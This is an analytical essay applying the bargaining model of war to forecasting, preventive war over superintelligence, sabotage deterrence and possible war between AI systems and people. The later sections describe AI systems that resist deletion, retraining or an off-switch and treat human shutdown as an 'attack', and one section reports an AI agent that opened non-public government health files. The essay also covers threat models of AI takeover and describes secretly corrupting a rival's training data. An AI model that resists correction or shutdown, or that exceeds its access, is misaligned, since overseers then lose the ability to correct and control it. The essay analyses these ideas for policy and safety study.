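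Carroll and Kenkel also used their measure to repeat an earlier study of when states fight. Contrary to the original study, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has far more power. This is close to Powell's prediction that the risk of war depends on the gap between what states have and what they could expect to get by force. In this case, a better estimate of p produced better evidence for the bargaining model.

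The same data can still lead to opposite conclusions. *The Balance of Power and War* analyses one dataset in two ways. In the analysis of which country in a pair starts a conflict, stronger countries started more of them, which seemed to support the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace. But very unequal pairs fought less when the analysis covered only whether a pair fights, which seemed to support the opposite theory. The paper could not explain the contradiction.

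The two results are compatible, since unequal pairs may fight less often even if the stronger country usually starts the fights they do have. But someone who had run only one of the analyses could have become confident in the theory it supported. People can disagree in this way without anyone keeping secrets, which is the kind of disagreement Kirshner has in mind.

National totals also leave out how well an army uses what it has. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that this skill largely explains who wins modern land battles. Since the First World War, artillery and machine guns have been deadly to troops in the open. Armies survive by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while their own fire pins the enemy down. In defence, they arrange their positions in depth and hold reserves behind them. In Operation Goodwood in Normandy in July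 1944, one of Biddle's cases, a British force with many more tanks than the Germans failed to break through a deep defence.

Anyone with a satellite photograph can count tanks, but it is much harder to see whether the crews can work with infantry under fire. Governments know more about their own units than outsiders do, so this skill is partly private information. But governments can also misjudge it, especially if their army hasn't fought for a long time, so two governments could share everything they know and still disagree about how well their soldiers would fight.

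### Forecasts of the Gulf War and the war in Ukraine

Before a US-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces in Kuwait in January 1991, few Western analysts doubted that the coalition would win, but many feared that thousands of Americans would die. The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing and lasted about 100 hours. About 150 Americans died in combat.

Those analysts were wrong about the cost of the war, c_A, rather than about p. A government that overestimates the cost of fighting should be more willing to settle, so this error can't explain why the war happened. Iraq's mistake was more dangerous. In July 1990, according to an Iraqi transcript, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. If he expected the United States to give up because of casualties, he had less reason to leave Kuwait.

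Experts then disagreed about why the war had been so one-sided. Many credited precision weapons and other new technology. Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology was so effective because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, and that a more skilled enemy with Iraq's equipment could have caused much heavier losses. Both explanations fit what happened in 1991, but they lead to very different forecasts of a war against a skilled army.

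In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996), Barry Watts, a former US Air Force officer, argued that technology couldn't remove friction, because friction comes from human limits, from information scattered across time and place, and from the way small events in combat can have large effects. But he thought technology could leave one side with much less friction than the other. If so, it can make victory more likely without making the details of the fighting easy to foresee. Even in 1991, coalition commanders misjudged the Iraqi retreat, and much of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best force, escaped.

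Forecasters were wrong about the fighting itself in Ukraine. In February 2022, many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days of a Russian invasion. They had detailed information about where Russian units were, but they overestimated the Russian army and underestimated Ukrainian resistance. A large group of experts can therefore agree on a wrong estimate, which Harsanyi's principle doesn't rule out.

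In the bargaining model, an error that both sides share shouldn't cause a war. If both governments had put Russia's chance of winning at 0.9, with costs of 0.1 each, Ukraine would have preferred very large concessions to fighting. It fought, so its leaders may have rated their chances higher than outsiders did. They may also have valued independence so highly that the costs of war seemed small, or expected Russia to break any deal. The decision to fight doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

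More evidence didn't necessarily improve later forecasts. In the autumn of 2022, Ukrainian troops quickly retook a large area near Kharkiv. Ukraine and its supporters hoped that an offensive the following summer would cut Russia's land route to Crimea. But Russia had meanwhile built deep lines of minefields and trenches, largely in line with Biddle's theory, and the offensive gained little ground. The fighting in 2022 had provided accurate evidence about the Russian army, but the army then changed how it fought. This complicates the idea that states learn the true value of p by fighting, because p can change while they are learning it.

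These two wars can't show how often forecasts fail. People remember them partly because the results were surprising, and pay less attention to wars that the expected side won in the expected way.

### Does AI make war easier to predict?

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and that both may be missing in war. These are reasons to doubt that AI would help states avoid war by giving them better information and so reducing their disagreement about p.

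Goldfarb and Lindsay set out the argument in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in drone footage is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to civilians would make it wrong to destroy the tank. They argue that easier prediction increases the need for judgement, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. The table shows where they think machines have the advantage and where people do.

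| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgement | People work with machines, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Estimating p for a whole war is closest to the bottom right of the table. There are few comparable wars to learn from, and the enemy tries to hide the most important facts. An AI system might predict very well when a supply convoy will arrive but be little help in predicting whether the enemy's soldiers will keep fighting if it does.

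Goldfarb and Lindsay even expect that making parts of war more certain will make war as a whole less certain. They point to earlier military computer networks, which gave commanders more information but left staff struggling to connect systems, get access to data and fix faults. AI could also bring more people into each decision, some of whom may be able to block it. Above all, an enemy can respond by inventing tactics that don't appear in the data an AI system learned from, or by feeding the system false data. Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reports that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect uncertainty and organisational friction rather than rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in military power.

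This argument is plausible and supported by historical analogies, but not by measurements. An enemy needs time to adapt, and a state with a large enough advantage might win before then. The claim that machines don't understand why their predictions matter also looks weaker now that language models can write long explanations of a state's aims and the risks it faces. The argument about data is stronger, because even a more capable system can't learn much from wars that have no close precedent.

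The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. In Payne's simulated crises, even the most accurate language model often misjudged its opponent's next move, although it had a reliable record of recent moves. Real commanders have less reliable data, but they can use specialised tools and teams of analysts, so the simulations are only a rough guide.

The fighting in Ukraine shows that surprise is still possible on a closely watched battlefield. Drones had made it hard to move troops near the front without being seen, but in August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region. In June 2025 Ukraine struck bombers at bases deep inside Russia, using drones it had hidden in lorries. These attacks fit the prediction that an enemy will change the problem. They don't show whether surprise has become rarer, because failed attempts get less attention, nor do they separate the effect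 of AI from that of drones and satellites. A direct test would compare dated forecasts made with and without AI tools against what happened, but armed forces rarely publish their forecasts.

In the bargaining model, AI's effect also depends on the kind of advantage it provides. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 0.7, B put it at 0.4, and the true figure was 0.55. If an AI system helps A find the true figure, A will accept 0.45. B will concede up to 0.5, so they can settle even though B hasn't changed its mind. If AI instead improves A's army and raises its true chance to 0.7, while B still believes 0.4, there is again no deal. A would find it hard to convince B of the improvement, because satellites can't show how good A's software is and a demonstration might help B defeat it.

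## Forecasts of war between states over AI

Several recent forecasts treat advanced AI as a shift in power that rivals might fight to prevent. They are mostly about the United States and China, the two countries leading AI development. They rely mainly on the commitment problem to explain why war might occur, and less on private information.

### The case for expecting a preventive war

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a short version of the argument, based directly on Fearon. Suppose one state is about to become the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That state might then outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons, or find a way to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could retaliate. Any of these could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or group of states could resist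 it. It could promise beforehand to leave the others alone, but nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. Its rivals therefore have a reason to attack while they still can.

Delaney calls this pre-emptive war, but in Fearon's terms it is preventive. The rivals don't need to object to superintelligence itself. If its owner could guarantee to share the new wealth and respect their independence, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

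Private information makes the problem worse. Satellites can show roughly how much computing a data centre can do, but not what software it runs. Companies may also increasingly keep their best systems for internal use. Delaney, however, thinks spies inside the leading project would give a rival a fairly good picture of it.

Whether a rival would attack depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leading state dominated it, and 20 in a war to prevent this. The rival sees a 50 percent chance that superintelligence will bring a decisive advantage, and a 60 percent chance that the leader would then use that advantage against it. The expected loss from waiting is 30, which is more than the loss from war, so the rival attacks. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

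| Change in assumption | Expected loss an attack would prevent | Cost of attacking | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The chance of a decisive advantage is 10% | 6 | 20 | No |
| The chance that the leader would use it is 30% | 15 | 20 | No |
| An attack has only a 50% chance of working | 15 | 20 | No |
| War would cost the rival 60 | 30 | 60 | No |

Delaney puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50 percent if one state alone develops superintelligence. A reader who had looked into the question replied that it was below 10 percent because reliably disabling an opponent's nuclear forces is so hard. In this example, that disagreement alone determines whether there is a war.

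In an essay in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that general AI, which would match capable people at most mental tasks, won't end nuclear states' vulnerability to each other's weapons. He worries more that it could spread weapons of mass destruction and damage social cohesion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that he thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some of the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

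Nuclear weapons also make preventive war harder to justify. If a nuclear war would leave the declining state with only 5 percent of what is at stake, Powell's condition for preventive war is met only if its rival is about to secure more than 95 percent. An ordinary lead in AI, even a large one, wouldn't be enough, which is why the forecasts depend so heavily on a decisive advantage.

The shift also has to be fast. Another of Delaney's readers expects AI to look like a benign commercial product for a long time and its military uses to arrive slowly, the way computers spread through armed forces. Each step might then be too small to be worth a war, even if the total change were enormous.

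Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not stop a determined project. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

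### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that doesn't want to wait has options short of war, such as sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give its owner lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If every state expects its rivals to disable such a project before it is finished, none has much reason to start one.

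They describe a ladder of possible attacks that begins with spying on developers' messages and devices. Hackers or insiders might then secretly corrupt the training data so that the finished system performs badly. Further up, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

In the bargaining model, sabotage can replace a promise by the leader to use a decisive advantage kindly, because a rival doesn't have to trust the leader if the leader never gets that advantage. Sabotage may also harm the rival much less than war would. If the rival lost 5 by attempting sabotage, instead of the 20 it lost by fighting in the earlier example, sabotage would be worth trying even with a 20 percent chance of success.

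Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default, because AI projects are so hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, put large data centres far from cities, allow inspections and refrain from fortifying their projects. They compare this restraint on fortification to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

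*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states more generally that each side must be able to see and sabotage what the other is building. The paper cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but they are a poor guide to the United States and China, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two cases closer to a contest between great powers, neither of which led to an attack: Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme.

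Mazarr (2026), of the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. This objection is strongest against bombing. A state might still try to corrupt one important training run, since it would lose relatively little if the attempt failed.

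Covert sabotage has a different weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that are easy to mistake for ordinary training failures. A developer who mistakes sabotage for bad luck will try again. And if a state proves that it can break into a system, it helps the owner fix the flaw. Japan had the same problem in 1904, when revealing its plan of attack to convince Russia of its strength would have helped Russia prepare.

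Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but worry about how long it would last. Better security could eventually protect AI projects from hackers and spies, leaving a missile strike as the only threat, which they think would be dangerously unstable. In the bargaining model, the rival would no longer have a way to act short of war, so it would again have to choose between waiting and war.

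A state could also try to make falling behind less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States invest in resilience and in ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. If a rival did the same and reduced the loss it would suffer if dominated from 100 to 60, its expected loss from waiting would fall from 30 to 18, and it would no longer attack.

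### Can the leader prove that it would hold back?

The leader could try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States might do this by turning one of Fearon's signalling models around. In Fearon's version, a state tries to prove that it is willing to fight. In theirs, it tries to prove that it isn't a threat. The game has three steps:

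1. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, while its rival knows only the odds. The leader chooses a signal of size m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive leader gains V_D by doing so and a restrained leader gains nothing. The rival loses V_B, which is greater than c.

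If the leader doesn't exploit its advantage, each side gets zero, apart from any loss from signaling. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader bears that loss.

| Signal | When the leader pays m | Can it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever happens | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whether or not it exploits its advantage | No |
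| Tying hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it gets m back if it holds back | Yes, if m is at least V_D |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a war. Suppose that war would cost the leader 20 and that exploiting its advantage would bring an aggressive leader 50. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and gain the 50. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too. By contrast, when states signal resolve in Fearon's model, the signal is less costly for a state that is willing to fight.

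Tying hands works by changing what the leader wants to do later. If the penalty for breaking its promise is at least 50, an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking it. The rival never learns which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both kinds make the promise and keep it.

A promise can reveal the leader's type only if an aggressive leader also fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival would catch up. With the same numbers, the aggressive leader would have to expect a loss of at least 20 from leaving the advantage unused, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 70. It would then refuse to promise and there would be a war, so the promise would protect only restrained leaders.

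A penalty large enough to deter a state from breaking its promise is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a state that dominates the world has little need for a good reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a loss that seems huge now might be trivial to a country that superintelligence had made far richer, and that country might be able to take the chips back by force.

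Two of their other ideas involve limiting what the leader is able to do:

- Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, and a refusing system might still help to build a successor without the same limits.
- Engineers could design weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. These would need to make up a large part of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about whether an attack had happened.

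Patell and Guest also worry that a restrained government could become aggressive as its power grew, or that a more aggressive one could replace it. In their model, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of either is greater than c/V_B, where c is its loss from war and V_B is its loss from being dominated. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the threshold is 20 percent. They present this as a threat to the promise described above, but a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive leader would also stop one that became aggressive later, so the threshold matters only if the penalty is too small, for example because the gains from dominance have grown.

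They conclude that proving restraint would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. It would be easier if rivals doubted either. This is reasonable, because in the earlier table, reducing the chance of misuse from 60 to 30 percent is enough. The reassurance also only needs to last until the rivals catch up. But some signals could backfire. A new law on AI weapons, for instance, might convince a rival that such weapons are close.

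### Would better information keep the peace?

A more hopeful forecast is that AI will weaken the causes of war in the bargaining model. Rendall and colleagues note that it could help states monitor arms control agreements, avoid human errors of judgement and make binding commitments. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. Human inspectors would be more likely to learn or leak secrets.

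Patell and Guest explain that verification has to establish both that the systems a state declares lack the forbidden abilities and that the state has no undeclared systems. AI inspectors could help a great deal with declared systems. But to rule out a secret project, a rival might have to track most of the country's large computing facilities, which few governments would readily allow.

Accurate information can also lead to war. In the earlier example, a rival that sees a 10 percent chance of its opponent gaining a decisive advantage has an expected loss of 6 and stays at peace. If inspections convince it that the chance is really 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 30 and it attacks. Delaney favours more transparency but acknowledges this danger.

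*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a well-informed AI can hurt the side it is trying to help. In one example, a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess gives it a payoff of −10, so without help it declines, and the attacker's best response leaves it with 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the truth, the defender will guess correctly. The attacker expects this and changes its move, which leaves the defender with 2.

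In another example, closer to AI-aided inspection, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI can publicly prove which. The table shows what each side gets under each of the attacker's three options.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Launch a minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
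| Hold back | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker can't tell a strong defender from a weak one and does best with a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. With the AI, a strong defender can prove its strength and avoid an attack. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, so the defender's average payoff falls to −3.5. The defender would do better if its AI could commit to saying nothing, but a strong defender would always gain by having its AI reveal its strength.

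Mattsson and colleagues wrote about AI advice in general, not about arms control, and their game has no bargaining, whereas a state that inspectors had exposed as weak could offer concessions instead of waiting for the attack. The AI also makes attacks less frequent in this example, because the attacker leaves strong defenders alone. The example therefore shows that a state could have good reason to refuse even accurate inspections, and that its refusal would look suspicious, but not that inspections cause war. An agreement that fixed in advance what inspectors could reveal would reduce this problem.

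### Governments and the companies that build AI

The forecasts treat each country as a unitary actor that watches its rival and controls its own technology. But in the United States, private companies are building the most advanced AI systems. A government may not know exactly what companies in its own country can do, let alone foreign ones.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can act on a computer without step-by-step instructions, opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September. A government that can take three months to learn that a foreign AI system has opened its files could easily miss a breakthrough inside a foreign laboratory. One incident can't show how often such delays happen, but it is some evidence against a theory in which rivals notice a shift in power and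 respond in time.

Slow recognition makes a planned preventive war less likely, because a government won't fight to stop something it hasn't noticed. But a government that overlooks several years of gradual change and then suddenly understands it will see one large shift in power, which in Powell's model is more dangerous than a series of small ones.

Weak control over companies creates another risk. If the files had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington was responsible. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. A government that thinks this way may mistake a company's accident for an official attack. Kennedy faced a similar question when Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission.

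Sometimes no single organisation is responsible. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Automated cyberattacks and defences from several companies might escalate in the same way before either government made a decision.

Companies also have different incentives from their governments. A company that wins the race may make enormous profits, while the whole country would suffer in a war to stop it. Jackson and Morelli call this kind of agency problem political bias, and it gives companies a reason to take risks that their government would avoid. Because states are organisations, the deliberate war that Delaney describes is less likely, but a crisis that neither government intended is more likely.

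The United States and China have taken a first step towards handling such crises. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November, so as of 7 October there was little evidence of how well the arrangement would work.

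A channel could help a government explain quickly that a company's system had acted without orders. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so the other side would have little reason to believe the explanation alone. It would be more convincing if the company also handed over records of what its system had done, or let the other side watch it shut the system down.

### Experts who disagree by decades

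Governments would also have to agree roughly on how soon AI could change the balance of power, and experts who see the same public evidence don't agree on this. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

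Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect general AI decades sooner. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of about 1,900 people for the date of the "first general AI system" was October 2032, according to a July 2026 copy of the site's question list.

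Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's experts were asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could transform weapons research long before it reached that standard. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the experts have no obvious reason to hide evidence from each other. This looks like the honest disagreement that Kirshner thought could cause wars.

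In this case, though, disagreement is dangerous mainly when the rival thinks a decisive advantage is more likely than the leader does. Suppose the rival puts the chance at 50 percent and the leader puts it at 10 percent. The rival has an expected loss of 30 and is ready to attack. The leader assumes the rival's expected loss is only 6, so it sees no need to give anything up to reassure the rival. If the estimates are reversed, the rival sees little to fear and there is no war.

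Uncertainty lowers the risk of preventive war as long as most governments doubt that a decisive advantage is near. They can foresee the harm from attacking a nuclear power much more easily than the benefit of stopping a technology that may not work. The risk could rise quickly if one government became convinced that such an advantage was near before its rival did.

In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty about how close general AI is, which gives governments more time to miscalculate. She suggests that faster development could make the world more stable. But it would also make any shift in power more sudden, and on Powell's account, sudden shifts make preventive war hard to avoid. Faster development is therefore safer if AI does not give anyone a decisive advantage, and more dangerous if it does.

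### Allies, third states and other companies

Adding more countries affects open war and sabotage differently. An attack on the leader would protect all of its rivals, but only the attacker would bear the losses, so each rival has a reason to leave the attack to another. Christensen and Snyder called this buck-passing.

Suppose every rival would lose 30 if nobody attacked, and an attack would always succeed but the attacker would lose 20. A single rival would attack. If there are more, and each decides without knowing what the others will do, the chance that at least one attacks falls to 56 percent with two rivals and 46 percent with three. These figures assume that all the rivals use the same strategy. If one were much more frightened than the rest, it might attack anyway, and rivals that could coordinate might share the losses from attacking.

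Sabotage is less risky and demanding than war, so a state has less reason to leave it to others. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival finds its project unacceptable. If five countries each had an independent 10 percent chance of being alarmed enough to attempt sabotage, there would be a 41 percent chance of at least one attempt. The risk of sabotage therefore rises with the number of countries, even though having more of them may make a deliberate war less likely.

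The leader would also find it harder to make a deal. It might share its technology with one rival in exchange for peace, but this could frighten another. As in the three-state example, there may be no deal that every possible group of rivals would prefer to attacking. Allies are part of this problem, because a decisive advantage would put them at the leader's mercy too. But a third country could make promises more credible by holding the leader's chips as security, as Patell and Guest suggest.

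A preventive attack is less attractive when a country has several successful AI companies, since disabling one would leave the others running. Competition could also narrow the leader's advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A rival that expects to steal or copy the technology within a year has much less reason to start a war over it.

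The greatest danger from third parties may be confusion about who is responsible. If a third country secretly sabotaged an American data centre, Washington might blame China. Beijing could use the new channel to deny it but might be unable to prove its innocence, and the saboteur would have good reason to stay silent.

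## Forecasts of conflict between AI systems and people

Some authors expect AI systems to be a side in a war, rather than something governments fight over. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) uses Fearon's model to ask whether a conflict between AI systems and people would turn violent.

He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. They don't have to be conscious. A goal here is just an outcome that a system reliably acts to bring about.

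In Goldstein's version of the model, side A wins with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the disputed resources. Both sides prefer any deal that gives A a share between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) to war (the paper misprints the upper limit). If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, both do better with any split between 40–60 and 60–40 than by fighting. He thinks people and AI systems would have unusual trouble agreeing on such a split and keeping to it.

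### Judging an AI system's strength

Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and Goldstein cites research that found systematic flaws in how developers design benchmarks. There is also no earlier war between AI systems and people to learn from. The two sides might fight over data and networks instead of land, and biological weapons wouldn't harm software. Developers can't fully explain how their systems arrive at plans, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may behave differently in a new situation.

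Goldstein recognises that this makes p uncertain without making the two sides disagree about it. If both put their chances at 50 percent because neither has any idea, they can still settle. He therefore adds reasons their estimates might differ. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, both sides have reason to bluff, and many people may not believe that software could be a serious opponent.

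In the example, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 percent. If people feel certain of winning, they will insist on at least 80 percent of the resources. An AI system that puts its own chance above 25 percent would then rather fight than accept what is left.

There is good evidence that AI abilities are hard to measure. It is less clear that AI systems would interpret evidence differently from people, since language models learn largely from human writing. The five models in Chupilkin's invasion experiment responded differently from one another to the same facts, so learning from human writing doesn't guarantee agreement. But the experiment didn't ask the models to estimate their own chances in a war against people, and the claim that people would be overconfident in such a war is only a prediction.

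### Promises from a growing power

Goldstein next argues that people and AI systems face a commitment problem like the one between declining and rising states. Suppose AI systems have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and will have an 80 percent chance in two years, and a war at either time would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting now is worth 56 percent of the resources to people. In two years, AI systems will be able to insist on at least 64 percent, which leaves people at most 36 percent. AI systems could promise to ask for less, but people would have no way to hold them to it.

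He gives three reasons to expect fast growth. AI systems have improved steadily as developers have used more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they can help build better AI systems. Sudden gains matter most, as they do in Powell's account of shifting power.

Goldstein relies on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) for evidence of sudden gains. It found that performance on some tasks jumped once models were large enough. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. For example, if a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right, a steady rise in its accuracy on each digit from 80 to 95 percent raises its score on whole answers from 11 to 60 percent.

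This reply is less reassuring about war than about benchmarks, because an attack may also fail if any one step fails. With the same improvement at each step, an attack that needs all 20 of its steps to work would go from a 1 percent chance of success to 36 percent. Steady progress in AI could therefore still produce a sudden shift in power.

Some deals that people and AI systems might want would themselves shift power. AI systems become weaker if they accept an off-switch and stronger if people let them improve themselves. Either concession could lead to further demands, as with the mountain pass.

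### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also asks whether the two sides could limit a war once it began. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

States often manage this with the help of what Schelling called focal points, obvious places to stop that both sides can recognise without discussing them. Examples include a coastline and the line between soldiers and civilians. Focal points work best when they mean the same thing to both sides. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities.

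Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war but doesn't give a number. He recommends better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, more trade, and a democratic role for AI systems. He also suggests giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that any fighting could centre on a border.

Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein also wants AI systems to have varied designs and loyalties to different countries so that it is harder for them to act together, but giving them a state of their own would make it easier.

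### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a simpler game to argue that conflict is the default under current law. A company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain one whose goals it dislikes. Either would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has reason to resist. In the game, each side can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Switching the system off counts as an attack by people.

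| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | Each side gets 1,000 | AI systems get 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI systems leave people alone | AI systems get 0, people get 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma and an extreme case of Fearon's problem of striking first. Peace produces 6,000 in total, so no division could give both sides the 5,000 each could get from a surprise attack.

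Salib and Goldstein chose these numbers to illustrate their assumptions, including that attacking is easier than defending. They acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games, including some in which peace is stable. Their conclusion that conflict is the default therefore depends on assumed payoffs that nobody has measured.

### Would legal rights make peace pay?

The obvious remedy, a law against deleting AI systems, would be fragile. Salib and Goldstein model it as a game in which people can still make AI systems work for them. If AI systems obey, they get 1,500 and people get 3,500, which is enough to stop an attack. But AI systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AI systems alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, and both sides would attack again.

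A contract not to attack wouldn't help prevent conflict, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it and won. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. For example, an AI system might agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce that contract.

In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a surprise attack. Trade raises the total value of peace above 10,000, so both sides can get more than 5,000.

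Even a large number of trades may not produce that result if people value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein ignore this discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth only 99.9 percent as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth just 3,000. The total can exceed 5,000 only if each trade keeps more than 99.94 percent of the value of the one before, which may be easy when trades are seconds apart.

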